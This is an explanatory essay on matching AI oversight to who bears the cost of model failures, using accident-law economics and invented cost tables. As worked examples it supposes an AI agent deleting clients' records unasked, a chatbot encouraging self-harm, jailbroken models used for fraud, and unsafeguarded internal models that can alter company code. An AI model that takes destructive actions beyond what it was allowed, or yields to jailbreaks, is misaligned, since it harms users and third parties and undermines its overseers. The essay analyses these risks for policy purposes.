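# Should oversight of AI depend on who bears the cost when a model fails?

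## What does it mean to match oversight to who bears the cost?

Matching oversight to who bears the cost is the idea that a company building an artificial intelligence (AI) model needs little outside scrutiny when the model's failures harm only the company, and more when they harm other people. Oversight means any check on a model or its developer by someone with the power to question or stop it, such as a company's own review board, an outside tester, an auditor, or an official who has to approve a release. The idea matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because only a handful of companies train them and those companies largely decide for themselves how much to spend on preventing failures.

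The reasoning comes from the economics of accidents. A factory owner has much more reason to buy sprinklers if a fire would burn his own warehouse than if it would burn only the neighbour's. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the same reasoning applies to AI systems that act on their own, and whoever bears the loss when an action goes wrong is the one who will invest in preventing it. Inspectors are scarce and inspections slow people down, so it seems sensible to send inspectors where the people who could prevent a loss would not bear it.

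The idea has a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, who bears the cost is one factor among several in deciding how closely to check a model. Someone who accepts only this form could still want auditors inside a company whose failures hurt nobody else, perhaps because the company does not understand its own model. In the strong form, there should be no outside checks when only the developer bears the cost. This much bolder claim requires someone to know in advance that a failure will stay inside the company, and it relies on the company to protect its own money.

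By the autumn of 2026, who pays when AI fails had become a political question. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but that legal experts doubted American law covers AI agents that go rogue. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicts that the policy will lead to fights over who pays. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan drafted a "CLAIM Act" to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A successful lawsuit moves a loss from the injured person to the developer, so relying on lawsuits is closely related to matching oversight to who bears the cost. If every injured person could sue and collect, the developer would bear the loss from every failure,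 and the case for inspectors would be weaker.

### Who can lose when a model fails

The developer is the company that trains the model. Suppose it lets the model tidy up the company's own servers, and the model deletes a week of experimental results. The developer pays to run the experiments again, and nobody else is worse off.

The deployer is the firm or person who puts the model to use, and may also be its developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency that buys access to a language model and builds a customer-service chatbot on it. When a user asks about the terms for cancelling a booking, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers.

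A customer has a contract with the developer or the deployer. One example is the traveller who believed the chatbot, cancelled too late and lost the refund. The traveller's loss is separate from the agency's embarrassment and may be larger.

A third party, or outsider, has no contract with either company and never agreed to the risk. One example is a plumber whom a search engine's AI summary wrongly describes as a fraud. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Such checking would do little to help the plumber, because it would be up to the customers he has already lost.

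### A worked example

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others and that the decision-maker does not take into account. To internalise a cost is to make the decision-maker bear it. Small tables of invented numbers are the usual way to show the effect of this, and the legal economist Steven Shavell uses them throughout his work, including in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002).

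Suppose a developer is about to deploy a model whose failure would cost the developer $20 million and outsiders $100 million. The developer can take no care, basic care or full care. The expected cost of each option is the cost of care plus the chance of failure times the loss. Basic care costs $1 million and leaves a 4% chance of failure, so the developer's expected cost is $1 million plus 4% of $20 million, or $1.8 million.

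| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of failure | Developer's expected cost | Outsiders' expected loss | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 2.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Basic | 1 | 4% | 1.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Full | 3 | 1% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

A developer that counts only its own costs picks basic care, which gives it an expected total cost of 1.8. Full care is best for society as a whole, with an expected total cost of 4.2. Going from basic to full care costs the developer 2 and cuts the chance of failure by three percentage points. That reduction is worth 3.0 to the outsiders but only 0.6 to the developer, so the developer stays with basic care.

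The developer in this table stands to lose 20, which is enough to make basic care worthwhile. That care also removes 60% of outsiders' expected loss without their paying for it. How much protection outsiders get depends on how much of the loss falls on the developer. With these numbers, a developer that stood to lose less than about 17 would take no care, and it would take full care only if it stood to lose more than about 67 of the total 120. The result is harsher in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), where the amount of checking varies smoothly instead of in three steps, and a deployer that bears less than the full social cost checks too little. The share a deployer bears shrinks towards zero where liability law is weak or where the harm is diffuse and slow to appear.

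Full care can also be less than the most care anyone could take. If a fourth level of care cost 5 and cut the chance of failure to 0.5%, society's expected cost would rise to 5.6, and an overseer who insisted on it would be wasting money. Shavell makes the same point with an example in which moderate care costs society less than high care, although high care prevents more accidents.

Nobody has a table like this for a real frontier model. The chances of failure are guesses, and so are the losses from the worst failures. Even a developer that stands to lose everything can bear only a tiny part of the total loss. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil observed that a company that destroyed the world would destroy itself too, but would not feel this as a loss on the scale of eight billion deaths.

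### Coase and the bargain that would make inspectors unnecessary

A well-known reply to the table comes from the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected to asking only how to restrain the party that does the damage, because protecting the neighbours from a factory's smoke also harms the factory. He argued that we should look for the arrangement that produces the most value, and that people who can bargain freely will find it regardless of who is legally liable.

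He gives the example of a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he pays the farmer $3 for keeping that steer. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. Either way the third steer costs him $3, so he keeps the same number of animals, and the law affects only who ends up richer.

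The same bargain is available in the table above. Taking full care instead of basic care costs the developer 1.4 more (3.2 minus 1.8) and saves the outsiders 3.0. If the outsiders paid the developer 2 to take full care, both sides would gain. If the law instead made the developer pay for the whole loss, the developer would choose full care without being paid to. The model would be equally safe in both cases, without an inspection.

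Coase called the assumption that bargaining is free very unrealistic. Somebody has to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and then check that the other side keeps to it. Suppose the outsiders' $100 million loss is spread over 100,000 people who would lose $1,000 each. Full care is then worth $30 to each of them, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Each would also prefer the other 99,999 to pay, and most of them don't know that the model exists, let alone that it puts them at risk. Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, similarly concludes that in practice the contracts in Coase's argument soon become complicated and expensive to arrange.

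Coase also observed that a landowner who controls a whole tract has no need to bargain, because he weighs the cattle against the crops in his own accounts. The strong form describes a similar case, in which a developer's model can damage only the developer's own property. When smoke affects a vast number of people, Coase allowed that direct government regulation might do better than either bargaining or merging everyone into one firm, although he warned that governments also have costs and make mistakes. He therefore left room for regulation in roughly the cases where strangers bear the loss.

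### Why customers can sometimes protect themselves and strangers cannot

Customers already deal with the firm, so if they know the risk, they can buy elsewhere. Shavell imagines a product that costs 10 to make. Without care, the buyer's expected accident loss is 9 per unit. Care adds 2 to the cost of each unit and cuts the expected loss to 3. A careless firm can sell at 10, but a buyer who knows the risk adds the expected loss and sees a full price of 19. A careful firm sells at 12, for a full price of 15. Informed buyers therefore choose the careful firm, without any action by a court or regulator.

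This argument is weak where buyers know too little about what they are buying. An earlier article, *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), uses the example of diners who know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but cannot tell one kitchen from another. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene therefore cannot charge more for it, so every kitchen stays dirtier than diners would like. A bank that buys access to an AI model can test it for months and insist on a warranty, but someone who taps "accept" on a phone is in the same position as the diners.

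Even when companies bargain hard, the developer may spend too little on safety. In Tsoy's economic model, a developer sells access to its AI to several competing deployers. Only the deployers suffer when the AI misbehaves, but the developer still has a reason to make it safer because deployers will then pay higher fees. However, the developer's safety training benefits every deployer at once and the fees return only part of that benefit, so the developer may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

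People outside a transaction cannot protect themselves by refusing its price. In the example from Shavell's 1980 article, a taxi passenger compares the fare with the convenience of the ride, but the pedestrian whom the taxi might hit has no part in the transaction. If the driver does not have to pay for such accidents, the fare is too low and people take too many taxi rides. An AI developer's customers are like the passengers. They may care a great deal about whether a coding agent damages their own files but hardly at all about whether it damages somebody else's, and some would pay extra for a model with fewer restrictions. A contract between developer and deployer can settle which of them pays for what, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that it does not extend to the person harmed.

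*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) distinguishes two basic rules in accident law. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the courts require. Either rule can make the developer take the outsiders' 100 million into account without banning the activity. Wentworth uses the old case of a steam railway whose sparks set fire to crops. A railway that has to pay for the fires can go on running trains, provided the trains are worth more than the crops.

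### Why developers can mishandle even their own losses

The strong form assumes that a developer will be careful with its own money. Research on insurance partly supports this. People tend to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss, a problem called moral hazard, but according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), it is typically worse for harm to others than for harm to oneself. A driver with generous insurance still does not want a broken leg. It is less clear how far this applies to companies, which cannot be physically injured. A company that loses a data set loses money and time, and companies misjudge both.

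Overconfidence can lead a developer to take too little care. Suppose the developer in the table believes its model is half as likely to fail as it really is, at every level of care. It expects to pay 1.0 with no care, 1.4 with basic care and 3.1 with full care, so it chooses no care instead of basic care. This raises its true expected cost by 0.2, from 1.8 to 2.0, and the outsiders' expected loss by 6.0, from 4.0 to 10.0. The developer will be slow to learn from its error, because nine times out of ten nothing goes wrong.

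Rivalry can lead developers to the same choice even when they make no error. Suppose basic care delays a release, and a developer that releases later than its rival loses 0.5 in sales to that rival. If both take basic care, each has an expected cost of 1.8. If only one skips it, that developer's expected cost is 1.5 and the careful one's is 2.3. Each is better off skipping care whatever the other does, so both skip it and end up at 2.0, with neither gaining sales. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists this race among the main reasons frontier companies underinvest in safety, along with their inability to pay for the largest harms they might cause and the slowness of regulators. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also treats developers' voluntary action as insufficient, citing competitive pressure combined with harms that fall on users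 and the wider public.

The 20 million is the shareholders' money, but the manager who decides how much care to take may have different incentives. The manager may have to find the 1 million for basic care in this year's budget, may have a bonus that depends on releasing on time, and may have changed jobs by the time anything fails. Taking no care would then look cheaper to the manager than basic care, although the shareholders would want basic care. A manager who would be fired after any failure might instead insist on full care at the shareholders' expense, which in this example would also suit the outsiders.

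A defender of the strong form can answer that companies routinely waste their shareholders' money without being inspected for it. That seems right when the loss stays inside the company, because bad judgement is then a problem for the owners. But the developer in the table makes one decision about care, which covers both its own loss of 20 and the outsiders' loss of 100. Where a failure can spread, a developer that handles its own loss poorly is also mishandling everyone else's.

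### Other ways of deciding how closely to check

Regulators more often start from something other than who bears the cost, such as severity, the size of the possible harm. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a bill that would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. A regulator who considered only severity would treat a developer's loss of its own billion-dollar data centre like a billion dollars of damage to other people's hospitals, though these are opposite cases for a regulator who considers who bears the cost. The slandered plumber's loss is far below any such threshold, but it falls entirely on an outsider.

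Oversight could instead depend on a model's capabilities, whoever uses it. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" tend toward this approach. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how they call for a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially. Testers can measure at least some capabilities in advance, whereas they can only forecast whom a failure will harm. Capability also affects who could be harmed, because a model that can break into computer networks may damage things belonging to people its developer has never heard of, while one that cannot operate a network can damage only what its developer gives it.

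Regulators can also set rules by field of use, with stricter ones for AI that sorts job or loan applicants than for AI that filters spam. This often roughly tracks who bears the harm, since the rejected applicant did not choose the software. It works less well for a general-purpose model that one company uses for a dozen different tasks.

The weak form is compatible with all of these. A regulator might choose which models to examine based on their capability, and how closely to examine them based on who would bear the loss. The strong form is not compatible, because it would exempt any developer who alone would bear the loss, no matter how capable the model or how large the loss.

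### Internal research use

The hardest case for matching oversight to who bears the cost is internal research use, where a developer uses its own models to run experiments, write code, test models or build their successors. The most advanced systems will be used this way first, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Kwon and Casper describe how such use differs from a public release. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request and lack the safeguards customers would get, such as refusal training, filters and limits on access. These models may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs. Users, journalists and independent researchers, who often notice when a released model misbehaves, can't observe this use. The developer seems to be in the position of Coase's landowner who owns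 the whole tract, since it is also the deployer, has no customer, and bears the loss if an experiment is ruined. But whether a failure can harm outsiders depends on what the model can connect to. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that by October 2026 incidents with AI agents, some of them during testing and before any commercial release, had intensified the European argument over who should answer for the harm.

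## Who can prevent an AI failure most cheaply?

The person who pays for an accident is often not the person who could have prevented it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi built a theory of accident law on this difference in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He thought the law's main purpose was to keep down the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The way to do this is to hold responsible the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could avoid the loss at the lowest cost.

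Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, calls this a justifiably influential simplification, although he disagreed with much else in the book. Calabresi added that courts and information cost money, so a rule that always finds the right party may be more expensive than a cruder one. He also held that justice limits what the law may do to save money, but according to Posner he never clearly specified the limit. Posner's larger complaint was that Calabresi condemned negligence law without studying how it worked in practice. Arguments about who could cheaply prevent AI failures have a similar weakness, since almost all rest on reasoning and very few on measured costs.

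### The Calabresi and Hirschoff test

In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned the idea into a test for courts in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*. In a negligence case, a judge or jury works out whether a precaution would have cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent. Under the new test, the court would decide only who was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That party would bear the loss, whether or not the accident was worth preventing. Calabresi and Hirschoff expected courts to find this easier, because it is simpler to tell who knew more about a risk than to put a price on it.

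One of their examples is a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. Suppose it is the only medicine that will save the user's life. A warning does not help much, because users cannot tell who will be harmed and have nothing else to take. The manufacturer may not be able to make the medicine safer today, but it can compare the cost of the lost legs with the cost of research into a safer one, so it should bear the loss. The answer changes if the product is a cosmetic with many substitutes and a simple test shows who is at risk, because users can then decide for themselves whether to use it.

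A lawnmower manufacturer that warns against mowing near rocks should still be liable to a passer-by hit by a flying rock, because people will predictably ignore the warning. But someone who drives the mower along a pavement is a better judge of that risk than the manufacturer. Similarly, an AI company that forbids fraud in its terms of use can still expect some customers to attempt it.

Insurance complicates the test because leaving a loss with the victim does not make the victim more careful if an insurer will pay for it. Calabresi and Hirschoff therefore compared the groups that finally bear a loss, who may not be the people it first falls on.

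### Paying, preventing and knowing

Basing oversight on who bears the cost of a failure tends to conflate three parties that can be different: the one who bears the cost now, the one who could prevent the failure most cheaply, and the one who knows enough to judge whether preventing it is worthwhile. Suppose a company builds software on a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes, and a summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. The patient bears the cost. The software company could have prevented the omission cheaply by copying the allergy list word for word into every summary. The clinic's doctors, who read the summaries every day, may be the only people who know how often something goes missing.

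Calabresi and Hirschoff noticed part of this problem. They accept in a footnote that one party may be best placed to judge a risk and another best placed to act on it, and that a court then has to weigh the first party's advantage against the second's.

A developer that alone pays for its model's failures clearly has the first role and probably the second, but it may not understand its model well enough to have the third.

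### Four failures compared

The table applies the three questions to four invented cases. The answers are judgements, and the reasons for them follow.

| Failure | Who bears the loss at first | Who could avoid it most cheaply | Who knows enough to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A business agent deletes records | The business and its clients | The business, by keeping backups; the developer, by limiting what the agent does unasked | The business knows what the records are worth; the developer knows how often the agent errs |
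| A chatbot encourages self-harm | The user and the user's family | The company running the chatbot, together with the developer | The company running it, if it looks at whole conversations |
| A user commits fraud with a general model | The person defrauded | The fraudster, who will not; then the victim, the bank or the developer, depending on the fraud | The fraudster; everyone else sees only part of it |
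| A thief steals a model's weights | The developer and anyone the thief attacks | The developer | Mainly the developer |

Suppose an accounting firm lets an AI agent tidy its files, and the agent deletes the tax records of 200 clients. A nightly backup might cost the firm $600 a year. If each client instead spent $30 worth of time keeping a separate copy, the total would be $6,000. Most clients also don't know the firm uses an agent. The developer could train the agent to ask before deleting anything, which might cost a few dollars per customer if spread over thousands of firms. But an employee may click "yes" without reading the question, so the firm still needs the backup.

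*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a similar division of responsibility. The agent's provider would answer for actions the customer didn't authorise and for failing to keep logs, while the account holder would answer for knowingly overriding a required warning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* criticises current rules for leaving the person who approves the last step open to blame, but not the designer of the memory or retrieval system that caused the error. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that there is no established legal doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents, although legal scholars have suggested suing for defective design or making companies give up profits they earned unjustly at other people's expense.

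In the chatbot case, the user is the victim and is poorly placed to weigh the risk during a mental-health crisis. A warning on the screen is about as useful as the one on the medicine. The developer can train the model to recognise a crisis and respond safely, which benefits every chatbot built on it. The company running the chatbot decides how much of a conversation the model can take into account. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) discusses a chatbot that treats each web search separately, so it can't connect a prompt about a school shooting with searches for a particular high school's map and local gun shops. The paper shifts responsibility from the model's developer towards the designer who cut the memory between turns and released the chatbot without safeguards. The same reasoning applies to a user whose despair is obvious only from several messages read together. To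 read them together, the company has to store private conversations, and it will sometimes interrupt people who are only writing fiction. Where one company both trains the model and runs the chatbot, it can take all of these precautions itself.

A fraudster could prevent the fraud at no cost by not committing it, and *Delegation Rights* makes account holders responsible for fraudulent instructions. But Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted courts to be realistic about whether a party can and will act. A fraudster who works abroad under a false name will probably never pay, so naming him as the cheapest avoider would not protect anyone. The victim could spend five minutes phoning a supplier before paying into a new bank account, and a bank could delay an unusual transfer. The developer could refuse suspicious requests and close accounts, but a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice reads the same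 whether or not the invoice is real, so stricter refusals would also inconvenience honest customers.

A developer sued over such a fraud might reply that the user "jailbroke" the model, or tricked it into ignoring its safeguards. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the developer could argue that the jailbreak broke the chain of causation between its own conduct and the harm. It would have to prove who the user was and that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly also that the model's safeguards were sufficient. If courts require proof of sufficient safeguards, developers will have a reason to build them even though the fraudster is more to blame.

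The stolen weights are the easiest case. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Customers who use the model over the internet never hold the weights, so they can't guard them. The thief's later victims can secure their own computers, but all of them would have to do it, without knowing anything about the attacker. The developer and any data centre it rents can restrict access to the weights and watch for unusually large transfers. The developer already has some reason to do this, because a rival could use the stolen model, but that commercial loss may be a small part of the total harm.

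### Are AI companies usually the cheapest avoiders?

The libertarian Cato Institute argued that when users break securities law, the AI provider is usually not the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. It was opposing the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act, a US Senate bill that would make AI providers liable for such violations unless they took reasonable steps to prevent them. A stockbroking firm already has a compliance team that knows the rules. Even an individual investor can usually get legal advice about one planned trade for less than it would cost an AI provider to guard against every possible violation by every user. Cato conceded that having one clearly liable party could make the legal system cheaper to run, but it expected the worse incentives to outweigh the saving. Claimants would also tend to pursue the AI company because it is rich and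 well known, so it would end up paying for other people's wrongdoing.

This argument is persuasive for honest users who might break a complicated rule by accident, but weaker for deliberate fraud, since a fraudster won't pay for advice on how to follow the law. Its strength also depends on how specific the precaution is. A provider can't learn the securities law of every country for every customer, but if its model readily helps people spread false rumours about a company's shares, the provider can correct that once for everyone.

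Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that AI companies are often best placed to find cost-effective ways of reducing risk. The Institute for Law & AI published their comments, but they were writing for themselves. They want companies to pay for harm and choose their own precautions, because officials would struggle to write detailed rules for a technology whose best practices are still developing. This appears to contradict Cato, but Weil and Arnold mostly compare AI companies with policymakers, while Cato compares them with their users. A company might know more than a regulator about how to make its model safe, but less about how to obey securities law than a stockbroker who uses the model.

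Weil and Arnold would let a stockbroker and an AI provider agree by contract on who pays for a compliance failure, except when it harms third parties. Calabresi and Hirschoff generally favoured letting a third-party victim recover from either the manufacturer or the user if both were better placed than the victim to weigh the risk. The manufacturer and user could then settle between themselves who finally paid. But a court might refuse the claim if one of them could obviously have avoided the harm most cheaply and the victim had sued the other.

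### When a rule for one company weakens another's effort

Often more than one party can reduce a risk, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that exempting any of them encourages that party to invest too little. In an example from Calabresi and Hirschoff, an accident would cost $100, and the injurer could prevent it for $5 or the victim for $50. If careless victims cannot recover anything, the injurer may skip the $5 precaution, knowing that the victim will either spend the $50 or lose in court. When the victim spends the $50, preventing the accident costs $45 more than necessary.

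*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a rule can also make a product less safe. In its model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. Either company can make the product safer, but each further improvement costs more than the last. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

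In the simplest example, revenue equals the product's final safety score, and raising the score by some amount costs the square of that amount. If the two companies split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each raises the score by 0.25, for a total score of 0.50. Each then receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a score of 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will still profit slightly from reaching 0.49 alone, spending 0.2401 to receive 0.245. The developer also receives 0.245 and spends nothing. Its profit rises, the specialist's almost disappears, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

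| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| 0.50 from the developer, 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The last row shows why companies might welcome regulation. Both would gain if each did more, but neither can rely on the other to keep a promise to do so, and the rule makes that promise binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for costs of this form, some weak rule for the specialist alone will backfire whenever the two companies share revenue. Only minimums below the level that the companies would have reached anyway can backfire, and the range that does is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue.

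In a 2026 Fast Company Middle East article, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect their ingredients but places no duty on their suppliers. Laufer concludes that debates about which single actor is best placed to prevent harm focus on the wrong question. That is a fair criticism of applying the Calabresi and Hirschoff test once to a whole failure, but it is weaker if a regulator applies the test to each precaution separately and requires the accounting firm to keep backups and the developer to limit what its agent deletes. The model also leaves out injured third parties. Safety has value in the model only because customers pay for it, so the model shows how companies shift effort onto each other but not how much protection third parties need.

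*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) does include outsiders in its model. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe course and a risky one that could harm a client, and can buy advice from an AI. The AI sometimes "hallucinates", and its advice is then no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the advice, which catches some hallucinations but not all. The developer can spend money to make the AI more accurate, but the expert cannot see how much it has spent.

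If the expert is liable for the harm, the expert checks exactly when checking is worth the cost. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it pays no damages and cannot charge more for an improvement that buyers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert has less reason to be careful.

One set of numbers in the paper shows how large this effect can be. The risky course is worth 4 to the expert. If chosen blindly, it has a 30% chance of going badly, which would harm the client by 20 and the expert's reputation by 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The paper's formulas imply that a liable expert will not take the risky course on the AI's advice if the AI is reliable less than about 14% of the time. Between 14% and 89%, the expert checks the advice, and above 89% follows it unchecked. If the developer is liable instead, the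 expert follows favourable advice without ever checking it.

The better rule can therefore change as the technology improves. Making the expert liable can be better only while the AI's output is worth checking. Once the AI is accurate enough to use unchecked, De Chiara and colleagues find that the developer should be liable, since that at least gives the developer a reason to make it more accurate. Splitting the damages encourages both checking and accuracy to some extent, but increasing the expert's share improves checking at the expense of the developer's incentive. Excusing any expert who has checked leads to too much checking, some of it done only to escape liability.

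De Chiara and colleagues also find that if buyers could see how accurate the AI was, making the expert alone liable would lead both sides to the best decisions. An outside tester who published reliable accuracy figures could therefore partly substitute for liability, and Weil and Arnold likewise expect outside evaluations to help companies write better contracts. De Chiara and colleagues also consider a firm that bears all the harm itself, for example by losing sensitive data while using AI to develop internal software. Making that firm legally liable would change nothing, because it already has every reason to check. This supports matching oversight to who bears the cost, but only for the firm's own conduct. If the firm bought the AI from another company and can't see how accurate it is, the seller still has no reason to improve it.

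### Deciding who is responsible and how much to check

The Calabresi and Hirschoff test is most useful for deciding who should be responsible, and it can be applied to whole categories of accident. They observed that courts almost always hold people who use explosives liable, because arguing about the rare victim who was better placed to judge the risk would cost more than it saved. For ordinary products, courts let the manufacturer argue that the user was the better judge. Stolen model weights are like explosives, and a simple rule that the developer pays would rarely put liability on the wrong party. Business agents are more like ordinary products, because the risk depends so much on what access the customer gave them.

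Making a company responsible for harm has little effect if the company expects never to pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. A harm may therefore never be connected to the developer, even if the developer could have prevented it more cheaply than anyone else.

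The test also only compares the parties with each other. The medicine's manufacturer was better placed than its users even if it could do almost nothing to make the medicine safer, and a developer can likewise be the best judge of its model and still judge it badly. Suppose two developers hold equally dangerous model weights, and one lets six employees copy them while the other lets six hundred. Each can prevent a theft from its own servers more cheaply than anyone else can, so the law would make both responsible on the same terms. Someone would have to inspect their security to learn that the second developer needs much closer oversight.

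## Does strict liability or negligence make developers more careful?

Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm even if it was careful, while negligence makes it pay only if it was careless. In the basic economic theory, a developer that can afford the damages takes the same precautions under both rules. The rules have different effects when the damages are more than the developer can pay. They also have different effects on how much risky activity the developer takes on.

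### What counts as reasonable care

The usual economic definition of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was on board, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone there. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Reasonable care requires the precaution when B is less than P × L, a test lawyers call the Hand formula.

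Economists usually apply the formula to one extra precaution at a time. In the earlier worked example, a failure of the developer's model would cost outsiders $100 million. Basic care costs $1 million and reduces outsiders' expected losses by $6 million. Full care costs another $2 million and reduces those losses by another $3 million, so both steps save more than they cost. The fourth level of care would cost a further $2 million but save only $0.5 million. A court that knew these figures would require full care and no more.

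If the developer can pay everything it might owe, it chooses full care under either rule. Under strict liability it bears the outsiders' loss as well as its own loss of 20 million, so its expected costs are 12.0 million with no care, 5.8 million with basic care and 4.2 million with full care. Under negligence the first two figures stay the same, because a developer that takes less than full care must still compensate the outsiders, but the cost of full care falls to 3.2 million because the developer then owes them nothing.

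### How much of a risky activity to do

The difference between 4.2 and 3.2 is the outsiders' remaining expected loss of 1.0, which they bear themselves under negligence. In his 1980 article, the source of the taxi example, Shavell showed that both rules lead to proper care if everyone is well informed and able to pay. Only strict liability also makes injurers choose the right activity level, meaning how much of the risky activity they do.

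Suppose the developer is considering one more deployment of the same kind, which would bring in 3.8. Under negligence it expects to spend 3.2, so it goes ahead and gains 0.6. The deployment costs society 4.2, so society loses 0.4 overall. Under strict liability the developer would bear the whole 4.2, so it would drop the plan.

Strict liability has a weakness too, because people who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid danger. Shavell found that no liability rule leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity. The weakness matters less when AI failures harm strangers, since few people can avoid a model they have never heard of.

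### A developer that cannot pay in full

Now suppose the developer has only 60 to lose, including its own loss of 20. If the model fails and the developer is liable, it can pay outsiders only 40 of the 100 it owes them.

| Level of care | Strict liability, can pay in full | Negligence, can pay in full | Strict liability, 60 to lose | Negligence, 60 to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
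| Basic | 5.8 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Full | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Under strict liability, this developer stops at basic care. Full care would cost it 2 more and cut its chance of losing 60 by three percentage points, which is worth only 1.8. Under negligence, a developer that takes full care has met the standard and owes no damages if the model still fails, so it loses 20 instead of 60. That is worth another 0.4, which brings the total benefit of full care to 2.2, more than the 2 it costs.

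Economists call someone who cannot pay full damages "judgment-proof", and Shavell analysed the problem in a 1986 article. A judgment-proof developer is partly indifferent to the harm it might do. In the table, the developer's figures under strict liability would be the same whether outsiders could lose 100 or 100,000.

In this example, negligence does better only for developers with between 55 and about 67 to lose. Those with more take full care under both rules, and those with less take basic care at most under both. Negligence also works only if courts recognise carelessness. The developer with 60 to lose would go back to basic care if it had more than a one in eight chance of getting away with it. A developer able to pay in full would keep to full care until that chance passed 65%.

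### Weil's case for strict liability

American law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, because they can do great harm even when people are careful. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat developing frontier models the same way.

Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts ask too few questions. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, if OpenAI ran all the standard tests before releasing a model, and someone then jailbroke it to run an enormous scam, OpenAI would probably owe nothing. Weil thinks this would be true even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Since nobody yet knows how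 to make advanced models reliably safe, following best practice may not be enough. The responsible choice may be to wait, which a developer has a reason to consider if it must pay for all the harm its model causes.

One objection is that this would slow innovation. Weil replies that customers can pay for the liability through higher prices. If a model does more good than harm, the developer should still be able to sell it at a profit. Liability would hold back a release only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, and he thinks society should want caution in that case.

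Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, thought it was too early to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI are still forming. Weil (2025) wrote *The Case for AI Liability* in reply. Unsettled norms are a bigger problem for negligence than for strict liability, because a court applying strict liability does not have to decide what a careful developer would have done.

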